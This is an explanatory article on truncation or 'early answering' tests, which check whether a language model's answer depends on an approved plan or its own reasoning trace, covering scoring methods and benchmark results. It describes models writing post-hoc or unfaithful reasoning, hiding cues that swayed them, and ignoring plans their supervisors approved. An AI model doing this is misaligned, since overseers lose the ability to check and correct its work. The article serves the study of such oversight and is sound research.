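# Truncating a Plan to Test Whether a Language Model's Answer Depends on It

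## Why test whether an answer depends on the plan

People who use large language models for longer tasks often have the model follow a plan, a list of steps that someone has reviewed before the work begins. The truncation test is a way to check whether the plan, or any other text between a question and the model's answer, affected the answer.

Suppose a company's finance director asks a language model whether the company's loan agreement allows it to pay a dividend this year. A planning system first drafts six steps: find the clause that restricts dividends, take net debt from the audited accounts, take earnings as the agreement defines them, divide debt by earnings, check for exceptions, and compare the ratio with the limit in the clause. The director approves the steps, and the model correctly answers "no". That answer doesn't show whether the model used the plan. The model may have worked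 through all six steps, guessed from the wording of the question (companies well within their limits rarely ask), or seen a news story about the company in its training data. A longer output wouldn't show this either, because a model can choose its answer first and still write six headings with a paragraph under each.

The list in this example is an approved plan, meaning steps or subquestions that a person or a supervising system has accepted before the work starts. The executor is the language model that receives the plan and produces the answer or the actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, describe a common arrangement for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A planner writes the plan, the plan goes into the executor's prompt, and the executor then chooses one action at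 a time, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), who study agents that repair software, call such a plan "advisory" in *From Plan to Action*. Much like the director, they worry that unless somebody checks, there is no way to tell whether a successful repair came from sound strategy or from a benchmark solution that leaked into the training data.

To check adherence, both groups compare the log of the agent's actions with the plan. Oota and colleagues define plan adherence as the extent to which the actions complete the declared steps, and they measure it separately from task success. Liu and colleagues score whether each phase of the plan occurs, whether the phases first occur in the right order, and whether the agent does things that the plan leaves out. The dividend question produces no such log. Even when there is a log, comparing it with the plan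 doesn't show whether the plan influenced the actions. An agent that always locates a bug, reproduces it, patches it and tests the patch will comply perfectly with a plan to do that, but it would have done the same without the plan. Testing whether the plan made a difference requires removing it and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes, and Liu and colleagues did delete the plan from the prompt in some runs.

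Executors usually write some text of their own. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must find the share of the whole population that has at least four. It writes that it needs 24% of 30%, calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and arrives at 7.2%. Another prompt then asks for the single most likely answer.

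An experimenter can stop the model early and send that last prompt, for example after the sentence about the 30% and before any multiplication. The conclusion the model then states is called a forced answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses "forcing" in this sense, to mean keeping only the first *k* tokens of the trace (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and making the model answer from those.

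### Supervising the process or the outcome

Outcome-based supervision means evaluating a model's final result, while process-based supervision means evaluating each step, including the last. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which compared the two as training methods. Ought (2022), a research organisation that argued for supervising process, gives the example of a system that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based version learns from business returns and comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight, whereas a process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with tools for examining them thoroughly.

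A check of the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) treats such solutions as false positives. Uesato and colleagues measure them with the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which the trace contains at least one wrong step. They single out these cases because anyone with an answer key can discard traces that end in a wrong answer, while bad traces that end in a right one are much harder to find. Training can have the same weakness. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model rewarded only for a correct final result earns its reward however it got there.

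Approving a plan is an attempt at process-based supervision. The director does not know whether the company can pay a dividend, but she can tell a sensible method from a bad one. Her approval can affect the answer only if the executor uses the plan. If the executor would have returned the same answer whatever the plan contained, striking out a step or insisting on audited accounts instead of management's forecast would have changed nothing. She would have supervised only the plan's text. That leaves her with supervision by outcome, which works poorly here because she was relying on the plan to make up for being unable to check the answer. One correct "no" also gives her little reason to trust next year's answer, when the wording of the question may suggest the wrong one.

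*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that written reasoning may let people check how a model performs a task, but only if it reflects what the model did. The paper distinguishes two ways this can fail. In "ignored reasoning", the final answer stays the same even when someone shortens or corrupts the text. In "biased reasoning", some feature of the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, sways the model, and the written reasoning never mentions it. The truncation test targets ignored reasoning. Biased reasoning can pass the test, since the model's answer may depend heavily on text that the user's suggestion has already influenced.

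### Order, dependence and faithfulness

When people say that a model reasoned its way to an answer, they may mean that the text came before the answer, that the answer depends on the text, or that the text faithfully describes how the model reached the answer. These claims are easily confused, and a transcript alone shows only that the text came first.

The fact that a trace comes before an answer is weak evidence that the answer depends on it. A language model produces text one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. When it reaches the answer, that text includes both the trace and the original question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). Information can travel through the chain of thought (C), along P → C → A, or go directly, along P → A. The trace precedes the answer in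 both cases. Lanham and colleagues write that the model samples the reasoning first, "but this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Likewise, an approved plan sits in the prompt next to the question, and the executor can answer from the question alone.

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion. It can still appear before the answer, because the model can settle on the conclusion internally before it writes a word. If a model would give 7.2% straight after reading the television problem, its written multiplication may have no effect on the answer, even if it leads neatly to that result.

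An answer depends on a plan if changing the plan's text in a specified way would change the answer. An executor's answer might stay the same when all six steps are reworded but change when the last three are removed, and a supervisor would welcome both results. A claim that an answer "depends on the plan" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change.

Jia and colleagues describe a similar property called necessity. A chain of thought is necessary if perturbing it changes the answer. They present necessity alongside two properties that concern only what information the text contains.

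- Sufficiency holds when H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition is that little doubt about the answer remains once one knows the chain of thought.
- Completeness holds when I(A; P | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so the condition is that the prompt adds next to nothing about the answer once one knows the chain of thought.

None of the three guarantees another. In the dividend case, the executor's trace is sufficient if it sets out the whole calculation, because anyone can then name the answer from reading it. But the model may still have taken its "no" from the wording of the question, in which case the trace was not necessary. Jia and colleagues write that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone", so someone has to alter the text and see what the model does.

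Lanham and colleagues apply the usual definition of faithfulness to reasoning traces: an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about explanations of language-processing models in general. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because readers can only judge whether the explanation convinces them. This is a problem for anyone who supervises by reading, because a director who finds the executor's working sensible has learned only that it is plausible.

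They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can nearly always find some input where the two differ. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to rely on for a given model and task. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong (*Measuring AI Reasoning*, 2026).

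A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is unfaithful, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a careless colleague might add "I assume the answer is no" to the director's question. The executor picks figures to suit that remark, writes them down, and computes its answer from them. Deleting the figures may well change the answer, so the answer depends on them, but the trace omits the remark that determined which figures the executor picked. A model might also multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally, settle on 7.2%, and then write down that same multiplication. The written version is accurate but has no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept both possibilities. They argue for testing dependence anyway because reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful, and they present each of their tests as ruling out one class of failure,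 with no single test conclusive.

Once a plan has been approved, a supervisor mainly wants to know whether the executor's answer depends on it. The plan is an instruction written before the executor started, and it isn't meant to describe the executor's computation.

### Where the test comes from

The truncation test, which Lanham and colleagues call early answering, cuts a plan or trace at successive points and forces the model to answer from the part that remains. If the model gives the same answer from a small part of the text as it does from the full text, the answer did not depend on the rest.

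Researchers were testing explanations by deletion before chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests, in which researchers delete the input words that an explanation marks as important and expect the model's decision to change. If it does not, the explanation was wrong about which words mattered. Early answering applies the same test to the model's written reasoning, deleting part of that instead of part of the input.

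The motive for this test came from AI safety. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, later the first author of the 2023 paper, proposed externalized reasoning oversight, which means having a language model think out loud and checking the text for reasoning its overseers would disapprove of. This works only if the written reasoning is responsible for the model's conclusion, so the proposal needs tests of whether it is. The 2023 paper, written almost entirely by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, supplied several, including early answering. The concern has since spread to other laboratories. Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, would like to see more measurements developed, including ones that perturb a chain of thought and observe the final output.

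Because of this history, most of the evidence, including recent work, concerns traces that the tested model wrote itself. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) truncates traces to follow a model's confidence in its answer as more of the reasoning becomes available, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how the predicted answer switches over a single trace. Radhakrishnan and colleagues study something closer to plans, since their models break a question into subquestions before answering it, but the model writes the subquestions itself and no supervisor approves them. An approved plan reaches the executor from outside, as an instruction, and an executor may treat it quite differently from its own reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that evaluations of faithfulness have mostly used simple question answering, which differs considerably from an agent carrying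 out six steps.

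## How the test is run and scored

### The 2023 procedure

Lanham and colleagues truncated reasoning traces that the tested model had written. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, on subjects ranging from grade-school science to algebra and logic. The procedure was the same for every question.

1. The model wrote 100 traces. It picked each token at random from the likeliest candidates that together held 95% of the probability (nucleus sampling with p = 0.95), and a temperature of 0.8 tilted the choice further toward the likelier ones.
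2. After each trace, the experimenters asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer choice.
3. A standard program for finding sentence boundaries split the trace into sentences.
4. The experimenters cut the trace after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all *n* sentences. Each shortened trace took the place of the original in the prompt, followed by the same request for an answer.
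5. They compared each forced answer with the answer after the complete trace and counted how often the two matched.

The model has no room to reason between the cut and the answer, because its reply opens with fixed words ("The single, most likely answer is") and the experimenters read only the probabilities for the next token.

The trace for the television problem has four sentences. The first two only restate the question, the third does the multiplication, and the fourth gives choice (D) as the answer. Cutting the trace after zero, one or two sentences therefore gives the model almost no information beyond the question. If the model picks (D) only when the third sentence is included, it needed the written multiplication, at least when it must answer immediately.

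Traces in the experiment averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. A four-sentence trace has five cuts, so 100 such traces require 500 forced answers for a single question. To save computation, Lanham and colleagues used only the no-text baseline when they compared models of different sizes, counting how often the answer without any trace matched the answer with the full one. They found that this number was a good predictor of the full test's results, including how the eight tasks ranked.

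### Cutting the traces of reasoning models

Many newer models write their thinking, called the trace, between an opening and a closing marker, and then give the answer. This lets an experimenter end the thinking early without asking the model another question. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* does this with models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. After each sentence of a model's own trace, the experimenters insert the closing marker and the opening words of an answer, called the answer prefix, and the model completes the answer.

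The prefix depends on the kind of answer.

- For multiple choice, the model has instructions to reply in a fixed data format, and the prefix runs right up to the place where the letter goes. The experimenters record the most probable letter.
- For numerical problems, the prefix opens the box in which mathematical models usually put their final answer. The experimenters record the most probable token, which restricts them to questions whose correct answer is a single token.
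- For choosing a tool, the prefix begins a tool call and stops just before the tool's name.
- For web searches, the model writes out a whole query. Two queries count as the same if their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

The search task is the closest to what an executor with an approved plan usually produces, which is free text rather than an answer letter. With free text, the tester has to decide what counts as "the same answer". A memo concluding that the company may pay a dividend and one concluding that it may not could share nearly all their words, so a similarity threshold might count them as the same. In the finance director's case, extracting the "yes" or "no" and comparing that would be safer.

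### Choices that change the result

A cut can fall after a sentence, after a fixed number of tokens or after a fixed share of the steps. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) uses shares: from a trace of *L* steps, it keeps the first *T × L*, rounded down, for a chosen fraction *T*. Token cuts are finer but can land in the middle of an expression. A trace that stops at "0.24 × 0.3 =" leaves only the product to fill in. Sentence cuts mostly avoid this, though they count both "Wait." and a long derivation as one step. Shares make it possible to average traces of different lengths, but a cut at half keeps two sentences of a four-sentence trace and 72 of a 144-sentence trace. Lanham and colleagues avoided this mismatch by plotting traces of each length separately.

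The result depends on whether the model must answer immediately or may continue reasoning from the cut. If the television trace is cut after the second sentence, a model that must answer immediately has to do the multiplication internally, while one that may continue will write it out and reach 7.2%. Free continuation therefore tends to produce a flatter curve, because the model can replace what the experimenter removed.

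*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) ran both versions of the test on partial traces written by one model and given to another. The receiving model often did better when it could continue the reasoning. With forced answers, performance on AIME (a mathematics competition) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) stayed low until the model had received most of the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, the model did well under free continuation even with no trace. Forcing an answer tests whether the remaining text is enough for an immediate answer, while free continuation tests whether the model needs that text when it can write its own.

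Forcing an immediate answer can miss a step that matters when the model is allowed to keep reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its tests of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads for 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits, but it overlooks the leading zero. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. When the experimenters let the model continue from different points, its accuracy fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and jumped at sentence 13. Forced answers had an accuracy of zero and didn't show the jump, probably because the model had chosen the right calculation but hadn't done it yet.

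Across the traces studied, forcing an answer gave the most weight to sentences that calculate, while resampling the continuation gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step. This is a drawback of using forced answers to test plans. The step "Take net debt from the audited accounts" contains no result, so it may not affect an answer the executor has to give immediately, yet it could determine which figure the executor uses later.

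The wording of the answer prefix can also affect the answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) placed two prefixes after the same partial traces, in 46,360 pairs, and limited each reply to 32 tokens. Early in a trace, the answer depended on the prefix. The paper concludes that an early forced answer doesn't reflect a settled belief, since a settled but mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer with both prefixes.

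*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) tried three prefixes on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and its search method reached an accuracy between 94.4% and 94.6% with each. This is compatible with the result in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, where the accuracy of the two prefixes also differed by only 0.9 percentage points over all pairs. Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, and the truncation test compares individual answers. So the prefix should at least be identical at every cut, including the one at 100%, and trying a second prefix is an easy way to check whether an early part of the curve can be trusted.

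Some researchers score the cuts by accuracy instead of agreement. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* counts how many correct answers remain correct after a cut, and separately how many wrong answers become right. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) divides the number of correct answers after the first step by the number after the full trace, and calls the result the early commitment ratio. This ratio was below 5% for two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems. These scores suit research on saving tokens, where the aim is to stop early without losing accuracy. However, they don't detect a switch from one wrong answer to another. They also require an answer key, which the finance director doesn't have and doesn't need for measuring agreement with the full-text answer.

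### Artefacts of forcing an answer

A trace usually ends by stating its answer, and Lanham and colleagues report that their model almost always did so in the final steps. This makes the last part of every curve harder to interpret, because once the text contains "The correct answer is choice (D)", the model only has to copy the letter. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, when a finished trace explicitly stated a wrong answer, models followed it in 63% to 100% of cases, whatever the reasoning before it. The low early commitment ratio shows that the steps mattered while the model was writing, but when the same kind of model reads a finished trace, it tends to take the stated answer and ignore the rest.

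A jump at the last sentence can therefore come from copying. The simplest remedy is to delete explicit statements of the answer before making the cuts and check how much the curve changes. Long traces need more care, because they often contain an answer in the middle that is then questioned and replaced. In the trace about binary digits, 20 appears as an answer long before 19.

A second problem arises when the model resumes its reasoning inside the answer. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) added the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking." to prompts and found that reasoning models could still recover reasoning steps that the sentence was meant to suppress. Similarly, *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models with their thinking mode switched off still wrote out inferences before the answer, and did so more often as the range of possible answers widened. If this happens at the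 0% cut, the model replaces the deleted trace with a new one, and the experimenter records an agreement that has nothing to do with an early decision. Reading only the next token rules this out. A short cap on the reply limits it but may also cut off a legitimate answer. Open questions such as the director's need more than one token to answer, and resumed reasoning is most common on them.

Models are also rarely given partial reasoning followed by a finished answer, and they may respond badly to a cut trace for that reason alone. In *ThinkLess* (2025), accuracy fell when the experimenters inserted the closing marker early. The paper attributes the drop to the broken format of the output and holds that the model had already worked out the answer internally. That explanation is convenient for a method meant to skip reasoning, and accuracy would also fall if the model needed the missing text.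 To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to count unusable replies separately from changed answers.

Many replies can be unusable. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tracks how models interpret the words "some" and "or" over the course of a trace, dropped 1,163 of the "some" traces from Qwen3.5-9B because at least one cut in each gave an invalid answer, so the resulting curve describes only the remaining traces. Lanham and colleagues excluded their two smallest models from a set of addition problems because they did not reliably reply with an integer. How unusable replies are counted can change a score considerably. If 20 of 100 forced answers are unusable and 60 of the other 80 match the full-text answer, dropping the failures gives a same-answer rate of 75%, and counting them as changes gives 60%. Reporting the number of failures at each cut lets readers calculate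 both rates.

Truncation is still less disruptive than some alternatives. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces single steps with irrelevant facts, which can leave a trace that contradicts itself. It also includes truncation as a measure, partly because everything before the cut remains the model's own text.

Finally, an evaluation can truncate traces by accident, because every run has a token limit. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car must be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Thinking seemed to help in a first run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where the wrong recommendation appeared in 45% to 95% of replies, depending on the system prompt. Jo then read the 35 thinking-mode replies that had no recommendation and found that 31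 of them had been cut off by the limit before the model finished thinking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no reply was cut off, the wrong recommendation appeared in 85% to 100% of replies, and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends checking how often generation hit the length limit before trusting any score. Unfinished traces are harder to spot when the software adds an answer marker to them, as in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), because every trace then appears to have a normal answer. In that paper, 41.9% of test traces from a model trained with one method reached the limit on one benchmark, compared with 35.5% for the other method, so the paper treats its comparison of the two as descriptive only. In a truncation test, if the limit goes unnoticed, the supposedly full trace may already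 be cut short, and every further cut is then compared with an answer that was itself forced.

### The same-answer rate and the area over the curve

Let Aᵢ be the forced answer after *i* steps and Aₙ the answer after all *n*. The basic score for a given cut is the same-answer rate S, the proportion of traces in which Aᵢ = Aₙ. Plotting S against *f*, the fraction of text kept, gives the truncation curve.

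The area over the curve (AOC) condenses this into one number. The trapezoid rule, the usual way to calculate an area from a few points, joins neighboring points with straight lines:

AOC = 1 − Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ) × (Sⱼ + Sⱼ₊₁) / 2

Here *j* runs over the cuts from 0% up to the last one before 100%. Lanham and colleagues don't specify how they calculate the area. To combine traces of different lengths, they calculate an AOC for each length and average the results, weighting each by the share of traces of that length. If 60% of traces have four sentences and an AOC of 0.30, and 40% have six sentences and an AOC of 0.20, the task's score is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26.

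Two invented curves show what the single number leaves out.

| Text kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual curve | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Sudden curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

On the gradual curve, the average heights of the four segments are 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, which add up to 2.80. Each segment is a quarter of the width, so the area under the curve is 0.70 and the area over it is 0.30. The heights on the sudden curve are 0.50, 0.525, 0.775 and 1.00, which also add up to 2.80, so its areas are the same. But nine tenths of the sudden curve's rise falls between 50% and 75% of the text, and the last quarter of the text makes no difference.

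If these curves came from approved plans, the supervisor would conclude from the gradual one that every part of the plan changes some answers. The sudden one would lead her to look closely at the steps in the third quarter and ask what the final quarter is for. Relying on the no-text baseline alone would mislead her, because the gradual plan would look more influential (0.40 against 0.50) even though the areas are equal.

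Reporting where the curve crosses a fixed level preserves information about where in the trace the probability rises. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used traces in which a misleading cue had led a model to a wrong answer, and recorded where the probability of that answer reached 0.5. The median crossing came 35% of the way through the trace when the cue was false evidence, and 72% when the cue suggested an answer outright. The paper had no matching traces without a cue, so its results don't show how much of the late rise comes from the ordinary tendency to commit to an answer near the end.

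AOC also has a ceiling that depends on the question. Imagine a model that guesses at random until the last sentence and then copies the answer stated there. If it agrees with the full-text answer by luck at a rate *g*, and the trace has *n* sentences, the trapezoid rule gives it

AOC = (1 − g) × (1 − 1/(2n))

With five answer choices and four sentences, a model that can only guess until the last sentence has an AOC of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. With a yes-or-no question, the AOC is 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.44, even though the model is still only guessing until the last sentence. Models may also favor particular answer letters, which calls for a separate correction. The benchmarks in the 2023 experiment differ in the number of choices, so guessing could explain part of any difference in AOC between them. An AOC of 0.30 would be large on the director's question but modest on a question with hundreds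 of possible answers.

### Scores based on probabilities

The same-answer rate registers a change only when a different answer comes out. Suppose a cut lowers the probability of (D) from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still favors (D), so if the experimenter records the most probable answer, the rate stays where it was. Swaroop and colleagues measure such shifts with the drop in log-probability. For a question *q*, steps r₁ to rₙ and original answer *a*, the score for cutting from step *i* onward is

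sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

A score of *s* means that the answer has become eˢ times less likely. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 scores log 1.5, about 0.41. A low score means that the steps before the cut already determine the answer nearly as well as the full text does. The scale has no upper limit, so one large score can dominate an average. A single fall from 0.9 to 0.0009 scores 6.9, which is more than sixteen falls from 0.9 to 0.6 combined.

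Scores from different interventions are not interchangeable, even on the same scale. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained only for accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues report an average drop of 3.47 under truncation on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Replacing one step gave a drop of 0.58 when the model rewrote everything after it, and 0.43 when the later steps were left unchanged. Truncation scores highest because it removes a step and everything after it, including the final calculation. If that calculation remains, changing an earlier step has little effect on the answer.

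The same problem affects scores based on deleting one step at a time. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines a benchmark that removes each step in turn, takes the absolute change in the probability of the original answer, and averages over all steps. This score can't exceed 1, so extreme cases no longer dominate. But deleting the multiplication from the television trace while leaving "The correct answer is choice (D)" would probably change the answer's probability very little.

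Bogdan and colleagues compare whole sets of answers. They interrupt the model at each sentence and force 100 answers, which gives a distribution pᵢ, and then measure how far that distribution moved from the one before the sentence. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

D(pᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ) = Σₐ pᵢ₋₁(a) × log [pᵢ₋₁(a) / pᵢ(a)]

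If (D) has 90% of the answers and (B) 10% before a sentence, and the shares are 60% and 40% after it, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23. Each score covers a single sentence, so it locates a change precisely, and it can be calculated without comparing against the final answer. It doesn't show whether the change brought the model closer to its eventual answer. It also takes a lot of computation, since the traces averaged 144 sentences and 100 samples per sentence comes to about 14,000 forced answers per trace. If an answer appears before a sentence but in none of the 100 samples after it, the formula divides by zero, so the analyst has to add a small amount to every count.

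### Following a single trace

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* follows the forced answers A₀, A₁, … Aₙ along each trace, whereas the truncation curve averages over many traces. Its main quantity is the last-switch index t*, the largest *i* for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁. If the answer never changes, t* is −1. The paper counts all tokens after step t* + 1 as written after the answer reached its final value.

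A seven-sentence trace might give the forced answers B, B, C, B, B, D, D, D at cuts 0 to 7. The answer switches three times, the last time between cuts 4 and 5, so t* = 4. The single C is a transient flip, in which the model briefly leaves an answer and soon returns to it. Such flips are frequent. Qwen3-4B made about two per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on numerical ones.

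The paper filters out brief answer changes with hold-for-*k* smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared at *k* cuts in a row and keeps the previous answer until then. With *k* = 3 and B as the starting value, the example becomes B, B, B, B, B, B, B, D. This removes the C and leaves one switch, which comes two cuts late because the rule requires three Ds in a row. If the trace had ended one sentence earlier, the smoothed version would have shown no switch, even though the model's final answer was D.

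That matters for traces in which the answer appears only at the end, which are the ones where the answer depends most on the text. In long traces, smoothing mainly removes noise, but it can still change the main result. On numerical problems, it cut the average number of switches for Qwen3-4B from 7.15 to 1.64 and raised the share of tokens after the last switch from 42.6% to 51.8%. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, that share doubled from 16.4% to 32.9%. The increase comes from late flips, because one stray answer near the end moves the raw t* almost to the end of the trace. A claim about how much of a trace comes after the decision should therefore include the raw and smoothed figures and the value of *k*.

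A model may later change an answer that looks stable early in a trace. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* looked for the first point at which successive forced answers agreed. It found one in 679 of 684 traces, and half of these points came within the first tenth of the trace. Answers taken that early were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the completed traces. An experimenter who stopped at the first run of equal answers would have mistaken many temporary guesses for the model's final answer.

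### Measuring sampling noise

In the worked curves, the same-answer rate at 100% is exactly 1.00 because the test compares the full-text answer with itself. This hides any randomness in the answer. If the experimenter samples answers instead of taking the most probable one, two runs on identical text can disagree. Suppose the full text gives (D) with probability 0.9 and (B) with probability 0.1. Two independent answers then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If cutting the last quarter of the text left these probabilities unchanged, the expected same-answer rate at the 75% cut would still be 0.82, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the last quarter changes nearly a fifth of the answers.

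The remedy is to run the full text a second time and use the rate at which the two runs agree as the value at 100%. If the two runs for the gradual curve agreed in 90% of cases, the last point would fall to 0.90 and the area under the curve to about 0.69. The AOC would then be 0.31 measured against perfect agreement, but 0.21 measured against the 0.90 that identical text achieves, so about a third of the apparent sensitivity would be noise. This correction is approximate because a model that is less certain after a cut also gives answers that vary more from run to run.

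A repeat run should keep the text under test and regenerate what follows it. For a reasoning trace, the experimenter draws only the answer again, because a new trace would change the text that the test is meant to hold constant. Reading the most probable token, as the multiple-choice version does, removes most of the noise from redrawing the answer, although 100 traces per question are still a sample. For an approved plan, the experimenter keeps the plan and lets the executor do all of its work again. The executor then writes new reasoning and may take different actions, so two runs with the complete plan can differ much more than two readings of one trace. The experimenter can learn little about the plan from a few runs with the full version and a few with a shortened one until it is clear how often the full plan leads to the same answer twice.

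## Which tasks show dependence and which do not

In the 2023 experiment, one model's answers depended heavily on its own reasoning traces for algebra problems and hardly at all for grade-school science. Later experiments, which also truncated traces written by the tested model, showed a similar divide in reasoning models. Their results differ from one another on how far into a trace the answer settles.

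### Eight tasks in 2023

The table gives Lanham and colleagues' results for their 175-billion-parameter model. A larger area over the curve (AOC) means cutting the trace changed more answers. Accuracy is in percent and the gain is in percentage points.

| Task | Content | AOC | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
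| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the next line of a text | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
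| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

On the bottom three tasks, the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers forced before the last two sentences seldom matched the final one. A model that guessed until the last of four sentences would have an AOC of about 0.70, and even AQuA's AOC is well below that.

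Lanham and colleagues ran a second test, in which they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it. The tasks ranked in the same order, except that HellaSwag moved above MMLU. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of making the model answer from an unfinished text.

### Why the accuracy gain is a poor guide

The table offers little evidence that reasoning improves accuracy more on tasks where the model's answers depend on it more. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC but gains only one point of accuracy from reasoning. HellaSwag loses almost five points, yet its AOC is higher than that of four tasks where reasoning helps. The correlation between AOC and accuracy gain is 0.72 across all eight tasks, but −0.10 without AQuA.

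The two measures differ because accuracy reflects only the net effect of the changes. If reasoning corrects 15 answers out of 100 and makes 14 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, although 29 answers changed. So a supervisor can't rule out influence because the accuracy gain is small, or assume the text helped because its influence was strong.

Lanham and colleagues suggest two reasons why AQuA and LogiQA score so high. The model may rely on the trace because it does badly without one. Or, because both tasks involve logical reasoning, they may give the model a clearer cue that its answer should follow from what it has written.

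The table closely fits the explanation based on difficulty. The correlation between AOC and accuracy without a trace is −0.94, and leaving out AQuA barely changes it. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because an answer can change only if the model is wrong with the trace, without it, or both. On ARC Easy the model is wrong 4% of the time in each condition, so at most about 8% of its answers can change, however it uses the trace. On OpenBookQA the error rates would allow up to 34% of answers to change, but fewer than 10% did, so the model must have made many of the same mistakes with and without the trace.

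The two tasks that call for logic are also the two on which the model does worst without a trace, so the table can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of logical form. Lanham and colleagues therefore tested addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, which vary in difficulty but not in form. For a model of a given size, the answers with and without a trace matched more often on the easier problems, so difficulty alone can change how much an answer depends on the trace. Logical form may also have an effect, but testing for it would require tasks of equal difficulty and different form.

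Low accuracy may also be an imperfect measure of difficulty. TruthfulQA has the third-lowest accuracy without a trace, but MMLU and HellaSwag both have slightly higher AOCs. TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so the model may start with a wrong answer and write a trace that supports it.

### Recall and computation in reasoning models

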